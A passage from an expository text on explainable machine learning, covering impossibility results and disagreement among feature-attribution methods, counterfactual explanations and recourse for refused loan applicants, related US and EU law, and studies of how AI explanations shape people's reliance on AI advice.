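*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem with the toy model (x − 5)² is general. Its main theorem covers any method that is "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over the comparison population. A method is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's slopes along a path from a reference input to the case.

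Two more conditions are that the comparison population includes some cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but weighted sums don't.

The proof works by changing the model away from the input being explained. If the curve (x − 5)² stays the same near x = 1 but is raised between 6 and 10 until the average output goes from 10 to 16, the attribution at x = 1 falls from +6 to 0, although the model's behaviour there hasn't changed. Raising the curve further makes the attribution negative. Since any attribution can accompany any local behaviour, a user can't infer one from the other.

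Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a limit on tests. A user wants to know whether the output rises or falls with a feature, and has some rule for deciding from the attributions. Specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of saying "rises" when the output does rise, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance of saying "falls" when it falls. The theorem is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, and someone who always says "rises" gets 1 and 0. "No better than random guessing" means that no way of reading the attributions can guarantee a better trade-off than these. The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including ones that no training procedure would produce, so the result doesn't mean that half of all conclusions drawn from SHAP values are wrong.

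The theorem leaves open how often SHAP misleads people about real models. For one very small family of curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. By changing one feature within a tenth of its range, they tested whether attributions correctly showed if raising the feature raises the output and if the output is unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every test. LIME and plain slopes did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to chance. The image result matters less to most readers, since the features were single pixels and few people need to know the effect of brightening one pixel.

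People do draw the conclusions that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who analyzed cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival result.

Their alternative is to run the model again with the change in question. One extra run shows what happens to the applicant's score if her debt falls by a thousand. To find out whether a feature has any effect within a range, the user can try random values from the range and see whether the output changes. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does. By their formula, five runs then give the user a 92% chance of detecting a 1% change in output within a 5% change in the feature. For ten features changing together, such as the pixels of a watermark, they estimate that better than 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is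 practical for a small model, but the number of runs rises exponentially with the number of features. The user also needs access to the model, which a loan officer may have and an applicant usually won't.

### Why methods disagree

Different attribution methods often give different answers about the same prediction. The lender's rule shows that this can happen even when no method has made an error. Here are three attributions for the refused applicant:

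| Method | Income | Debt | Age of oldest account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 2 | −3 | 4 |
| Slope × her value | 60 | −30 | 8 |
| SHAP, against the average applicant | −20 | −6 | −24 |

The top row gives the effect of one more unit of each feature. The middle row gives each feature's contribution compared with a value of zero, and the bottom row gives its contribution compared with the average. All the numbers are correct, but each method ranks the features differently by importance.

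Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use feature attribution methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the raw numbers weren't comparable between methods. Instead, they compared the top features, their order and their signs, as well as the relative order of particular features such as salary and credit score.

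The researchers turned these habits into six measures. Applied to the slope and SHAP rows above, four of them look only at the top features, here the top two:

- Feature agreement is the share of top features that appear in both lists. Only account age does, so it is 0.5.
- Rank agreement also requires the same position. Account age is first in both, so it is again 0.5.
- Sign agreement requires a shared feature to have the same sign. Account age is +4 in one row and −24 in the other, so it is 0.
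- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and sign, so it is also 0.

The other two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features. Over all three features, the rank correlation is 0.5 and the pairwise rank agreement (the share of pairs in the same order) is 2/3.

The zero for sign agreement shows a weakness in these measures, because +4 and −24 are consistent. An older account raises the score, and hers is newer than average. One interviewee described two methods giving opposite signs to a bankruptcy in a loan refusal and called it "a clear disagreement". The methods may have disagreed, but opposite signs alone don't establish that.

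Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants with seven features each, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for more than one defendant. The methods generally disagreed more on credit data, which had twenty features. For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, LIME and Kernel SHAP largely agreed about which regions mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the input, had almost no correlation over pixels (0.001).

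In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and slope × value in 7% of those in which it appeared. Common reasons were that a method had better theory or a newer paper behind it, or that its output matched their intuition. These reasons have little to do with whether the explanation is accurate for the model being explained. Of the 14 respondents who had encountered such disagreements at work and answered a question about resolving them, 12 (86%) had only personal rules of thumb or no idea what to do.

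In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) offer an account of why the methods disagree. They show that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the model around one case with a weighted sum. The methods differ in which altered copies of the case they use and in how they measure the approximation's error. To make the copies, some methods add small random amounts to the features, others switch features on and off, and others shrink the whole input towards zero.

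Under a "no free lunch" theorem, a simple model that fits well in one neighbourhood always has another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the distance between the full model and the best simple model. For example, the tangent to (x − 5)² at x = 1 is accurate nearby but predicts −48 at x = 9, where the true output is 16. When the full model is itself a weighted sum, that distance is zero and the theorem sets no lower limit on the error. Otherwise, asking for the best explanation makes sense only after specifying which changes to the input it should cover.

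Han and colleagues propose choosing a method by checking whether it would return the model's weights if the model were a weighted sum. For features that vary continuously, slopes, SmoothGrad and the version of LIME that adds random noise all pass. Kernel SHAP and ordinary LIME fail because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For yes-or-no features, the recommendation reverses, and for features with several distinct values, none of the eight methods qualifies.

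The check is sensible for a reader who wants to know the effect of small changes, but it is too strict as a general rule. It would rule out SHAP for a loan officer who asks why a score is below average, even though SHAP gives a correct answer to that question. Experiments by Han and colleagues support limiting the check to questions about small changes. When they tested explanations of a life-expectancy model, the best method depended on how they changed the features. The on-off methods did best when features were set to zero, while slopes and SmoothGrad did best when small random amounts were added.

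Counterfactual explanations add another meaning of "important". *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) separates necessity (whether changing a feature would change the output) from sufficiency (whether keeping it fixed would preserve the output). The paper gives a model that approves a case when 0.45*a* + 0.1*b* is at least 0.5, with *a* and *b* between 0 and 1. If all values of *a* and *b* are equally likely and independent, then for a case where both are 1, SHAP gives *a* about 0.68 and *b* about 0.29. Lowering *b* to 0.49 is enough to reverse the approval, although a reader might conclude from the SHAP values that *b* is secondary. Feature *a* is not sufficient, because with *a* fixed at 1, half of the possible values of *b* still lead to refusal.

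In this example, feature a is more important on either view, but on real data the rankings can differ. Mothilal and colleagues scored features by how often they changed across a varied set of counterfactuals. On the twenty-feature credit data, the two features that came top by this score in 98% of cases were 13th and 18th in LIME's average ranking. Changing any one of the top three features from LIME or SHAP reversed the decision in fewer than half of the attempts. Changing the other seventeen almost always reversed it, though comparing one feature with seventeen is uneven. In a hospital admission model with 222 features, LIME and SHAP scores had almost no correlation with each other. An auditor who read only LIME's output might have concluded that demographic details played little part, whereas SHAP and the counterfactual score gave them more weight.

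### Defences and repairs

Attributions still have reasonable uses. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that the standard methods recover the behaviour of a model that is close to a weighted sum. A ranking of features can also be a good starting point, provided that someone then checks it against the model. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, tried this on 13 datasets with very large numbers of features, such as the words in a document or the films a person has watched. They removed features in the order given by LIME or SHAP until the model's decision changed. The removed features formed a reasonable counterfactual explanation, though not always the smallest possible. The LIME version did well overall and was a useful alternative to a purpose-built search that failed on some nonlinear models, but the SHAP version performed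 poorly when one of the two classes was rare. An inaccurate ranking does limited damage here, because running the model confirms whether removing the features changes the decision.

One proposed repair, described in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train models so that different explanation methods agree about them to an adjustable degree. A data scientist would then not have to choose between two charts, but both methods could still fail to answer the reader's question, as the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues implies for SHAP and Integrated Gradients. ILIV-SHAP, the 2025 variant tested on house prices, instead changes what the shares add up to, so that they concern a specified decision.

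*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. Two models can then fit the data equally well while relying on different features. Suppose a lender has both salary and total income on file, and retraining its model shifts most of the weight from one to the other. A faithful ranking must put salary first for one model and income first for the other, so it isn't stable. Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, has verified the proof.

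Its preferred fix, DASH, uses an ensemble of models instead of a single one. This should suit a data scientist who wants to know which features carry information about default. Unless the lender also makes decisions with the whole ensemble, DASH suits the refused applicant less well, because her refusal came from only one of those models.

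## Explanations for people who want a different outcome

The refused applicant's attributions of −20, −6 and −24 don't show her how to get a loan. She is 22 points short of the cut-off. If nothing else changed, she would reach it with 11 thousand more income, 7⅓ thousand less debt, or an oldest account 5½ years older. Despite its small attribution, debt is probably what she can change soonest, because she could start paying it off this month, while a raise of 11 thousand might take years.

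### Finding the nearest approved case

Each of those three changes is a counterfactual explanation. Anyone can work them out for the lender's rule by dividing 22 by a weight. For models that are too complicated for that, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turn the usual training procedure around. Their method keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the case instead, looking for the altered case x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

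λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real case, f is the model, y′ is the desired output and d measures how far x′ is from x. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises changing the case. The software raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating the distance d by dividing the size of each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (how far a typical person is from the median), then adding up the results. The same change then counts for less on a feature that varies more between people. Minimizing this distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

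Suppose the deviations among the lender's applicants are 12 for income, 4 for debt and 4 years for account age. The three changes then have distances of 0.92, 1.83 and 1.38, so the nearest counterfactual is an income of 41. The search would stop at an income of about 40 with λ at 0.01, leaving the score two points short of approval, and at 40.99 with λ at 1. If the deviation for debt were 9 instead, the debt change would have a distance of 0.81 and become the nearest counterfactual, even though the applicant and the rule were the same.

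The choice of distance also mattered when Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With ordinary squared distance, the search returned fractional and negative values for race. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, it returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the distance described above, it gave sensible results. For example, one student would have an average predicted score if her exam result were 34.

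For both Black students among the five examples, the counterfactual also changed their race to white. Students cannot change their race, but the counterfactual is evidence that the model's output depends on it, and a student could use that evidence to contest the prediction. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the output is independent of race, because it shows only some of the facts the output depends on.

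Counterfactuals can also expose wrong data. If the lender reports that it would have approved the applicant with a debt of 2⅔ thousand, and she knows she owes only 2 thousand, she has found an error in her file. Wachter and colleagues give this as one reason for treating features as independent, since a typing error in her recorded debt doesn't affect her income.

The nearest counterfactual may be useless to someone who wants to change the outcome by changing the facts. Ramon and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies a user as male because he watched *Die Hard*, *Taxi Driver* and *Mission Impossible*. Removing the three films from his record would change the classification, so the films explain it, but he can't undo having watched them.

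### Restricting the search to possible actions

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to get the desired outcome from a fixed model by changing inputs that are open to change. Their search is:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

The action a is a list of changes, and A(x) is the set of actions that are possible for this person. An action can't change her age, it can change a doctorate from "no" to "yes" but not back, and it must keep the number of credit cards a whole number. The cost function ranks the possible actions, for instance by how far each one moves her through the percentiles of the population.

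Suppose the applicant can raise her income by at most 5 thousand in the coming year, can pay off as much of her debt as she likes, and can't make her account older except by waiting. An income of 41 is now out of reach, but several other options remain. Ustun and colleagues call such a list a flipset:

| Change | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Debt from 10 to 2⅔ | 22 |
| Income from 30 to 32, and debt from 10 to 4 | 4 + 18 |
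| Income from 30 to 35, and debt from 10 to 6 | 10 + 12 |

For a weighted sum like the lender's rule, the method can also prove that a person has no options. In the experiments by Ustun and colleagues, the software took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest action or prove that none existed. An applicant with an income of 10, a debt of 2 and no account history scores −46. Under the same limits, she could gain 10 points from income and 6 from debt, which would leave her at −30, so she has no recourse even though the lender's rule is completely readable. An ordinary counterfactual search couldn't prove this, because it might miss an action that exists.

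The proof depends on the limits in A(x). If they are too tight, the software will wrongly report that some people have no recourse. Ustun and colleagues therefore prefer loose limits, and accept that some of the resulting "recourse" will be absurd, such as raising an income from $50,000 to $1 million. An auditor can spot those cases by their high values on the cost function.

### How often a list of reasons would help

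Lenders in the United States usually send refused applicants a list of up to four main reasons. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) write in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* that lenders typically choose these reasons with attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME. SHAP's top two reasons for the applicant would be account age and income. She can't make her account age faster, and the raise she could realistically get wouldn't be enough for approval.

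Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by a responsiveness score instead. The score for feature j is the probability that a random possible change to that feature would lead to approval:

μ(j) = P( f(x + a) = approval | a is a possible action on feature j )

The score for debt is calculated from every cut from 1 to 10 thousand, in whole thousands. Cuts of 8, 9 and 10 thousand succeed and the other seven fail, so the score is 0.3. For income, none of the rises from 1 to 5 thousand succeeds, so the score is 0. Account age also gets 0, because she cannot act on it. A list based on these scores would name only debt.

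The result depends on the assumed limits. If the lender thought her income could rise by up to 15 thousand, rises of 11 to 15 thousand would succeed, and income would score 0.33 and overtake debt. A high score also doesn't guarantee success. An applicant who reads "debt" and pays off 3 thousand will be refused again. Cheon and colleagues average over all possible changes because lists of reasons usually don't give an amount. Each score covers only one feature, so it misses combinations such as an income of 35 with a debt of 6. When every score is zero, the person may have no recourse or may need to change several things together.

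Cheon and colleagues tested standard lists of reasons by training models on three public credit datasets and listing up to four reasons for each refused person. This table covers logistic regression, which decides using a weighted sum. The second column gives the share of refused people who could have gained approval by changing one feature. The remaining columns give the share whose list named at least one such feature.

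| Dataset | One change is enough | LIME | SHAP | SHAP, changeable features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | 41.0% | 7.3% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 34.5% | 53.2% | 66.9% |

On the FICO data, 77.3% of the SHAP lists contained nothing that could help. Much of this was unavoidable, because no single change would have worked for 59.0% of refused people. Among those whom one change could have helped, slightly more than half got a SHAP list that included a useful feature. On the German data, none of the SHAP lists included a useful feature. A common fix, dropping unchangeable features such as age from the ranking, improved the lists but still left many people without a useful reason.

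The share of refused people who had no recourse under any explanation also depended on the model. In the FICO data, it was 22.2% with logistic regression and 53.1% with XGBoost, a tree ensemble. A lender that compared only the accuracy of the two models would miss this difference.

Lists built from responsiveness scores included only useful features, but this was guaranteed because the test and the scores used the same definition of "useful". The study shows that standard lists often give people nothing to act on. It had no human participants, so it doesn't show how many people would act on a better list.

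A reader who knows which feature to change may still change it by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant who was using 99% of her available credit. An XGBoost model would approve her at 66%, refuse her at 55% and approve her again below about 50%. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only income change that would lead to approval was a drop of at least 581. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists for this model named any feature that would reliably lead to approval if changed past some threshold in the direction most people would expect.

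### When one change causes another

A counterfactual that adds 11 thousand to the applicant's income assumes that everything else stays the same. But people with higher incomes often pay off debt, which would also raise her score. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use a causal model, a set of equations for how features affect one another, to include such side effects. Suppose that each extra thousand of income cuts her debt by 0.2 thousand. The calculation then has three steps:

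1. Work out the part of her debt that the equation doesn't explain. If debt = u − 0.2 × income, her current figures give u = 10 + 6 = 16.
2. Set her income to its new value, 30 + t.
3. Recalculate her debt with the same u. It becomes 16 − 0.2 × (30 + t), or 10 − 0.2t.

If her income rises by t thousand, her score rises by 2t from the income and 0.6t from the lower debt. To gain the 22 points she needs, her income must rise by 22 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 8.46 thousand instead of 11 thousand.

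Side effects can also make a change less useful. Suppose she pays off and closes her only credit card, and she has no other account. Her account age falls from 2 years to 0, which lowers her score by 8 points. A debt cut of 7⅓ thousand would then leave her at −8, so she would have to clear all 10 thousand to reach the cut-off.

Karimi and colleagues distinguish features that people can change directly, such as a bank balance, from those that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score. Telling someone to raise her credit score therefore doesn't identify an action she can take.

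The researchers tested the approach on 50 people in the German credit data whom a model had classified as risky. Advice that ignored causal links required on average 39% more effort than causal advice with one model and 65% more with another. For one 32-year-old man, the ordinary method's advice amounted to waiting six years, while the causal method's advice was to wait one year and ask for $800 less. However, the researchers estimated the causal equations by fitting straight lines to the data, and relied on the same equations to conclude that the easier actions would work. The reductions in effort therefore hold only if the causal model is correct.

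If each extra thousand of income actually cuts the applicant's debt by only 0.1, a raise of 8.46 thousand leaves her 2.5 points short. The simpler advice to earn 11 thousand more would still work, though she would be doing more than necessary. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, which is often unavailable. It also describes a method that needs only a diagram of which features affect which, and finds actions that are likely to succeed. A lender that is confident a raise won't increase her debt, but doesn't know how much it will reduce it, should advise her to earn 11 thousand more.

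### Why sound advice can still fail her

A lender knows how its model works but may not know an applicant's circumstances. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that counterfactuals and lists of reasons both rely on assumptions about those circumstances. For example, an applicant who learns that she needs a higher income might change jobs. If the model also uses length of employment, she could lose more points by changing jobs than she gains from the higher income, and an explanation that mentioned only income would not have warned her. To be safe, an explanation should also include what she needs to keep the same.

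The distance function has a similar weakness. Barocas and colleagues point out that one lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the job, while another's might make it $10,000. Neither figure measures how hard the change would be for this applicant. A lender could tailor its advice by collecting information about her health, family and plans, but she would have to give up her privacy to get advice meant to increase her control.

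Researchers have proposed giving people several counterfactuals and letting them choose. This is sensible, but Barocas and colleagues warn that it can reveal the model. In the lending example, three counterfactuals are enough to do so. From 11, 7⅓ and 5½, the applicant can work out that the weights are in the ratio 2 to 3 to 4. Any one of the three approved cases then gives her the cut-off, so she could predict every decision the lender makes. A firm that regards its model as a trade secret therefore has a reason to offer fewer options.

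The firm also chooses which options to offer. Lenders set interest rates as well as deciding whether to approve loans, so one change may qualify the applicant for an expensive loan and another for a cheaper one. Barocas and colleagues note that a lender could explain only how to get the loan that earns it the most. The applicant might never learn that she could have got the cheaper loan.

The model may change before she returns, even if the lender's advice was right. Suppose she spends a year reducing her debt to 2⅔ thousand, and the lender meanwhile retrains its model on newer data and adds 10 points to the cut-off. The extra year of account age earns her 4 points, so she is still 6 short and is refused again after doing exactly what the lender suggested. Barocas and colleagues report a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that anyone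 who makes the change gets the loan. The lender would then have to approve some people whom its new model rates as too risky. If the promise had an expiry date, the lender would have to approve fewer of them, and applicants could still plan around it.

Lenders object that people can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. The applicant could borrow 8 thousand from her brother, pay off the debt on her record and still owe the same amount. Suppose the lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it breaks even when 20% of borrowers default. Suppose also that 20% of people at the cut-off default, compared with 35% of people who score −22. If paying down debt makes her as safe as others at the cut-off, the lender breaks even and she gains a loan. If she has only moved the debt to her brother, her risk of default is still 35% and the lender loses an average of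 0.75 on her loan. If many people do this, the lender will probably raise its rates or its cut-off for later applicants.

Recourse can increase the number of wrong decisions even when people really do improve, because advice that brings people exactly to the cut-off moves them to where the model's predictions are least certain. For example, a lender that considers a default and the refusal of a good borrower equally bad will refuse anyone more likely than not to default. If it refuses a man with a 60% chance of default, it has a 40% chance of being wrong. If he then improves just enough to reach 50% and the lender approves him, its chance of being wrong rises to 50%.

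This is a reason to be careful about the measure as well as about recourse. An error count doesn't reflect that the man has become a better borrower and has the loan he wanted. A lender could also recommend a change that puts people well past the cut-off, though they would have to do more.

Another defence is to use features that people can't easily manipulate. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that unchangeable features can make a model more accurate and harder to game, but they can also leave people without recourse. Features that can change only when a person's ability to repay changes are better. Total debt across all lenders comes closer to this than the balance on one card, though it still wouldn't include the brother's loan.

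### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons in an adverse action notice. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular stating that this applies even when the lender uses a complex algorithm. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it does not depend on the circular.

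The regulation requires the real principal reasons for the refusal, so feature attribution is the closest match. A notice doesn't have to explain how to get a different result. Under the official interpretation that Barocas and colleagues quote, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

The same interpretation suggests two ways to choose the reasons, and they can give different lists. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants. For the lender's rule, this is the same calculation as SHAP, and it puts account age first and debt last. The other compares her with people who scored at or just above the cut-off. Suppose those people have, on average, an income of 32, a debt of 4 and an account age of 2 years. She is then 18 points behind on debt, 4 behind on income and level on account age, so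 debt comes first. A lender following the official suggestions could send her either list.

Replacing these reasons with advice about recourse could hide why an applicant was refused. A counterfactual about debt, for example, might not reveal that the refusal depended mostly on something the applicant can't change. Barocas and colleagues argue that applicants deserve to know which factors dominated a decision, especially since the Act is a law against discrimination. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people with no recourse and alerting developers or regulators instead. The alert is a good idea, but Regulation B doesn't allow a lender to leave out a principal reason because the applicant can't act on it. A better notice would give the principal reasons and separately list any changes that would lead to approval.

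European data protection law has moved closer to counterfactual explanations. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation contained no binding right to an explanation, and suggested counterfactuals as explanations firms could provide anyway. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a broader view of the law on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that a person in her position can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result.

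Under the ruling, the explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the applicant to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result. A counterfactual provides this information, which a SHAP chart alone lacks. A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which will weigh the firm's interest against the applicant's.

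Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for scoring individuals' credit. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This explanation must be broader than an attribution or a counterfactual. For instance, a bank would have to say whether a loan officer reviewed the score, as well as which facts mattered.

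Article 86 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties but covers only high-risk systems, so it is uncertain whether a refused applicant can rely on it before December 2027. Until then, the 2025 ruling gives her a firmer basis for demanding an explanation if the decision was automated.

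## How explanations change whether people follow AI advice

The refused applicant gets an explanation after the lender has decided. A loan officer sees one earlier, while she can still overrule the model, and her decision can then turn out in four ways:

| | She follows the advice | She overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct decision | Underreliance |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | Correct decision |

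Appropriate reliance means avoiding both overreliance and underreliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behavior, not a feeling or attitude.

An explanation can change how often the officer follows right advice, how often she follows wrong advice, or both. If the advice is right in a proportion p of cases, and she has only two options, the effect on her accuracy is:

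change = p × (rise in following right advice) − (1 − p) × (rise in following wrong advice)

Suppose the model gives the right recommendation on 80 of 100 applications. Without an explanation, she follows 70% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, so she makes 56 + 10 = 66 correct decisions. With an explanation, she follows 80% of the right ones and 75% of the wrong ones, so she makes 64 + 5 = 69. The explanation helps even though it raised her acceptance of bad advice by 25 points and of good advice by only 10, because good advice is four times as common. If the model were right on only 60 applications, the same changes would reduce her correct decisions from 62 to 58. The explanation helps only if the model is right more than about 71% of the time.

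Her accuracy can therefore rise while her judgement of the advice gets worse. She followed correct advice 20 percentage points more often than wrong advice without the explanation, but only 5 points more often with it. An officer who followed every recommendation would show no such difference and would still get 80 applications right.

### The dermatology experiments

Xu, Hu and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off in their 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The lead author, Orson Xu, repeats the preprint's main figures in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI news article about the published version.

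In the first experiment, 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether the mole in each was a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless nevus. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was always right about ten and wrong about two. Each participant saw the AI's output in one of four formats: the prediction and its confidence, a heatmap, similar images with the same label as the prediction, or a written rationale from GPT-4V. Some participants judged each photograph before seeing the AI's output, while others saw the output first and then reconsidered with it hidden.

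With the AI's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. This table shows the change for each format, in percentage points:

| Format | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as you would expect if the formats differ in how much they persuade people and not in how well they help people spot errors. The overall differences between formats weren't statistically significant, but when the AI was wrong, the rationale hurt significantly more than the bare prediction.

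The rationale came out ahead overall because this AI was right five times out of six. To find the accuracy p at which it would do no better than the bare prediction, set the two overall effects equal:

p × 13.4 − (1 − p) × 21.1 = p × 8.6 − (1 − p) × 14.6

p × 4.8 = (1 − p) × 6.5

p = 6.5 ÷ 11.3 ≈ 0.575

If the AI were right less than about 57.5% of the time, people would do worse with the rationale than with the bare prediction. But they could also decide without the AI. By the same method, they do better with the rationale than without the AI only if the AI is right more than 61% of the time, and with the bare prediction only above 63%. On these figures, people would do best with the rationale above 61% and best alone below that, so the bare prediction is never the best option.

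The calculation assumes the effects stay constant as the AI's accuracy changes, which is unlikely. People who kept seeing obvious mistakes would probably follow the AI less, and a weaker model would make mistakes on different photographs. The estimates are also rough because each person saw only two wrong predictions. If the rationale's true loss were two points larger, it would match the bare prediction at an AI accuracy of 64%, and if it were two points smaller, at 48%.

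The calculation also counts every error equally, although missing a melanoma is worse than raising a false alarm. AI assistance improved overall accuracy by 6.1 points, mostly by reducing false alarms. Accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11.1 points. Since half of the photographs showed melanomas, accuracy on those photographs rose by only about one point.

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They typed up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, with advice from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Without the AI, they put the correct diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases, and its advice raised this by 21.5 points. The gain was largest with the bare prediction (25.8 points) and smallest with the written rationale (17.7). In the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians performed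 best with the prediction alone. This matches the averages, but the difference between the bare prediction and the rationale could easily be due to chance, since the preprint's 95% interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction to 4.4 in favour of the rationale.

Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy in any format. Xu and colleagues credit the physicians' expertise, but a simpler reason may be that most of them were wrong when they worked alone, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. The physicians' confidence did track their accuracy more closely with rationales (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08), which could help them decide when to refer a patient.

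### Persuasion

Lay people found even poor rationales convincing. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative the explanations were. When the AI was right but its explanation was rated poor, a rationale improved lay people's accuracy by 11.7 points more than a heatmap did. Rationales for wrong predictions could also sound reasonable. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the rationale cited the mole's mismatched halves, a standard warning sign.

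In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people used predictions from GPT-4o to judge whether someone earned above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. They saw the prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive rationale. People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral rationale than with none. More persuasive wording didn't make them follow it more often, and the extremely persuasive version may have put people off.

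An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy didn't improve because the rationales increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, even though participants learned the correct answer after every case. About 30% of participants who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI, compared with 31% of those who saw neutral rationales and 23% to 24% of those who saw either of the two persuasive kinds. These differences weren't significant.

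In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), Khanna, Wang and colleagues tried to measure how much people overrate advice that comes with reasons. They gave 257 medical students in Wuhan 15 cases each, with five possible drugs per case. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. Half of the students also saw GPT-4o's reasoning. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time, compared with 62% for the students in an earlier test.

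When the AI was right, the explanations raised the share of points on the correct drug from 87.4% to 93.7%. When it was wrong, they lowered that share from 14.3% to 9.4%. The net effect was 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, or about +3.3 percentage points. Another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, has the same number of students and decisions but reports the two effects as +4.3 and −4.6. These imply a net gain of about 1.9 percentage points, but that version reports 3.2. The effects have the same direction in both versions, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

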